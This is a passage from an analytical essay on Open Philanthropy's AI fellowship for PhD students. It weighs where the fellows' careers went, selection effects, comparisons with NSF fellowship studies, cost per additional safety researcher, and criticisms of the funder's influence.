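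The result for 2018 is more reliable because it covers all seven fellows. None of them has a job aimed mainly at alignment or catastrophic risk, but only Berkenkamp had named safety as a research aim when he was a student. Most of the class continued roughly the work they had described to Open Philanthropy.

Job titles are also a poor guide to the value of the work. Both rules put Brown outside safety, although he helped create models that write out their reasoning, which overseers can read. He now warns publicly that this written reasoning is becoming less reliable. The same models also made AI much more capable, and counting posts cannot show which effect matters more. A post at a safety organisation also doesn't prove that its holder has reduced any risk.

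The public record is also skewed toward the better-known fellows. Reporters followed Brown and Gomez through 2026, so it is easy to find their views and when they held each job. Fong and Gauthier have left little beyond a staff page and a list of publications, and a fellow who quietly did useful safety research inside a company might leave even less.

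## How much of this the fellowship caused

Nobody knows what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, so a list of their good careers is weak evidence that the programme worked. A fellow who went into AI safety counts in the programme's favour only if the money, the freedom or the other fellows made that career more likely or the research better.

### Students who would have done well anyway

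In the first four rounds, Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. A funder this selective will have successful fellows even if its money changes nothing, because it chose students who were likely to succeed (a selection effect). Brown and Maddison, for instance, had already won best paper awards. Students could also apply if they had other funding.

The fellows' motives make the fellowship's effect harder to judge than their ability does. Open Philanthropy also selected for interest in AI's long-term impacts, so fellows who later studied those impacts were carrying out a plan they already had.

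The fellowship can hardly have introduced Adam Gleave, from the 2022 class, to alignment research. About a year before Open Philanthropy made him a fellow, he was already helping to decide whose alignment research to fund at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. The fund's set of reports *May 2021* (2021) includes his explanation of a $60,000 award to a computer scientist who was moving into the field.

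The fellowship could still have made a difference to students like him. A student who wants to work on safety may give it up because their supervisor's grants pay for something else, and independent funding would let them continue. In a table of careers, that student looks the same as one who would have continued without the funding.

### What fellows and the funder reported

Fellows' own statements could help tell these cases apart. Gauthier described plans in his note about his selection, and Chen and Jin recommended the funding to others in their post, but neither text covers what the fellows would have done without it.

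Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fellowship. The nearest thing is a survey from autumn 2020, which Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes as an attempt to learn what had brought people into work on the long-term future and helped them do more good. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers considered especially promising, in fields that included technical AI safety and biosecurity, and 217 replied. It paid each of them $200 for a survey that took perhaps three hours.

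Respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them. The written findings do not mention the AI fellowship, and Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure. The survey would have been a poor test of the fellowship in any case. Rose thought that most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, by which time only the first class had been announced. He also warned that it mainly collected success stories and had very little about people who had turned away from this work.

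In the survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the things that had helped respondents when they chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without one. Staff advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, partly because Open Philanthropy could see who had given each answer. Fellows might be similarly generous if Open Philanthropy asked them whether its fellowship had helped.

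Two other results are indirectly relevant. Respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, before most people start a PhD, so a doctoral fellowship would reach many people like them after their interest had formed. On one measure, respondents also gave about 30% of the credit to specific people and 40% to organisations. This makes it plausible that the community Open Philanthropy hoped to build among the fellows mattered, but does not show how much.

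Outside assessments offer just as little evidence. A yearly review of AI safety organisations, written for donors, described the fellowship in 2019 but did not judge it because its author had a conflict of interest. The same review called Brown's multiplayer poker program something of a milestone but did not connect it to the fellowship. Independent reviewers are hard to find because so many qualified people in the field have taken Open Philanthropy's money or may want to. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracks more than 600 participants and alumni of nine other fellowships, over 10% of whom went on to another fellowship. Even if it had covered Open Philanthropy's fellows, it would not show whether the fellowship affected where they went.

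### Comparing winners with near-winners

A better test compares fellows with applicants who almost won. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) makes this possible for its Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of study, by publishing the names of both winners and runners-up. The runners-up receive an "honorable mention" but no money.

*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 3,678 winners and runners-up from 1995 to 2005. The researchers matched the two groups on field, year of application, type of university, gender and whether the student had already published, and followed them for ten years. Winning raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points. It had no statistically significant effect on whether a student's first job was a tenure-track post.

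Winners also published more, were cited more and built larger networks of co-authors. The effect was weaker among the top performers, although their citations still rose. Open Philanthropy's fellowship may also have had a weaker effect, because it was choosing from a very strong group.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. Before the final round of matching, 15% of winners and 12% of runners-up had published before the award, which suggests that the winners started out slightly stronger. They may also have differed in ways that public records don't show, such as determination.

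Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, had access to the application records, so they could compare applicants closer to the funding cut-off. NSF panels place strong applicants in a top group and a second group, and the agency funds only some of the second. They compared the funded and unfunded members of that second group, weighting the results to adjust for differences in background. Their data came from a 2012 survey with a response rate of 78%.

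The funded students were more likely to finish a PhD within ten years, but those who finished did not do so any faster. After graduate school they published more papers and won more grants. They also reported more freedom to choose their own research project, the most encouraging result for Open Philanthropy's approach.

On the downside, funded students reported fewer opportunities for training and were less likely than the runners-up to hold research assistantships, where students often learn by working on a professor's project. Graddy-Reed and colleagues had worried about the same thing but found that winners were more likely to publish with their advisers, so the money did not seem to isolate them.

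Bartolone and colleagues also found that about half of the fellows chosen from 2009 to 2011 in computing, and in most physical sciences and engineering, considered other fellowships in their field more desirable. Good computing students evidently had alternatives, so Open Philanthropy's applicants probably did too.

If Open Philanthropy's fellowship had effects as large as those Graddy-Reed and colleagues measured, its 41 awards would have produced about one additional PhD and two additional postdocs. But neither study measured whether funding draws students towards a particular subject, which is the main purpose of field-building.

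Open Philanthropy could try to measure the fellowship's effect by comparing the fellows with applicants it nearly chose, but the sample would be small. If 20% of near-winners went into safety work, a comparison of 41 of them with the 41 fellows would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if the fellowship had raised the share to nearly half. Some near-winners may also have received money from Open Philanthropy, which in the later period automatically considered all applicants for another early-career scheme. That would make the fellowship look less effective than it was.

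### What one more safety researcher might have cost

As an illustration rather than an estimate, the table below divides the recorded $8.71 million by the number of safety researchers who would not have done such work without the fellowship. No one knows that number, so the table shows the result if 50% of the fellows in safety work would have done it anyway and if 80% would have.

One or two of the 12 fellows with career figures had safety careers by the narrow count, and the first row uses two. This is unfair to the programme because it compares the careers of 12 people with the cost of supporting 41. The second row applies the rate of two in 12 to all 41 fellows. The third row would apply if all 13 fellows whose biographies mentioned alignment, human values or safety went on to work in the field.

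| Fellows in safety work | Cost per additional researcher if 50% would have done it anyway | Cost if 80% would have |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.7 million | $21.8 million |
| 6.8 | $2.5 million | $6.4 million |
| 13 | $1.3 million | $3.4 million |

The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest, so we can tell very little about value for money from the recorded spending until someone traces the other fellows. The calculation also assumes that all safety researchers are equally useful, and it leaves out both the benefit of helping a committed student do better work and any money the fellowship freed for others. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that NSF fellowships let them spend their own funds on more students, and Open Philanthropy's payments may have done the same.

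Money may not have been the main constraint either. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel wrote in 2022 that her team was offering more scholarships and other short-term support because she thought such funding often achieved more per hour of staff time than other kinds of outreach, though less per dollar. Her team did not run the AI fellowship, though Bergal was a member. The argument seems less persuasive for a programme whose staff had to read nearly 400 research statements to choose a handful of students.

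### The students with two funders

The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellowships. Its own panel also selected these students, and the institute might have paid their full costs if Open Philanthropy had not contributed. In that case, Open Philanthropy's half changed little for the five students and mainly left the institute with more money for other people. These five are among the 13 fellows with stated safety aims, so their selection is some of the best evidence that the fellowship reached the right people, but it does little to show that the fellowship changed what they did.

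The institute's narrower rules make its scheme easier to judge in one respect, because every fellow is supposed to be working on existential safety. But the rules also strengthen the selection effect, since applicants need a suitable research plan before they receive anything.

In *Fellowships*, a notice to applicants, the Future of Life Institute writes that it is "immensely proud" of fellows who have advanced research and joined leading institutions. These are again career outcomes with no comparison group. The notice gives no end date for the institute's 2026 pause, which covers its postdoctoral and AI governance fellowships as well as the technical PhD scheme. The notice does not suggest that the results were disappointing, so the pause is not evidence that paying for PhDs failed.

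### Two opposed criticisms

Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk could object that Open Philanthropy funded the wrong people, including Brown and Janner, who went to OpenAI, and Gomez, who runs Cohere.

Brown and Gomez were already working on more capable systems when Open Philanthropy chose them. If the selection effect means the fellowship deserves no credit for students who would have worked on safety anyway, it also should not be blamed for those who would have built more capable systems anyway. A funder that practises hits-based giving also accepts that many grants will fail.

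The objection is stronger for the applicants Open Philanthropy turned down. It had more than 180 candidates in 2018, and some may have cared more about catastrophic risk than the people it picked. A PhD also rewards papers that conference reviewers like, which can draw even a committed student away from unfashionable questions. The later, stricter wording suggests the staff may have come to share some of these doubts.

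Other critics think this kind of money has too much influence. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a movement with close ties to a few major donors and a culture shaped by rationalism, utilitarianism and transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond their current limits). They repeat the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and contrast it with AI ethics, whose researchers focus more on bias, transparency and power.

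The early classes are fairly good evidence against this charge, at least as it applies to the fellowship. They included Kalluri and Lydia Liu, whose interests were closer to AI ethics. But a funder can influence students before paying anyone, and hundreds of applicants a year had to relate their research to Open Philanthropy's concerns. Any influence on the fellows themselves was concentrated at Berkeley and Stanford, which train many future professors.

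Even so, the charge applies much more to the funder than to the fellowship. The fellowship's cost averaged about $1.7 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's AI grants totaled about $40 million in 2017 alone. Campos and Schiff also find that the conflict between safety and capabilities extends well beyond any one grantmaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

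The first criticism applies best to 2018 and 2019, when the fellows' interests were broad, and the second to 2022, when most of them already shared the funder's concerns. Both criticisms lack evidence of what these students would have studied if Open Philanthropy had turned them down.
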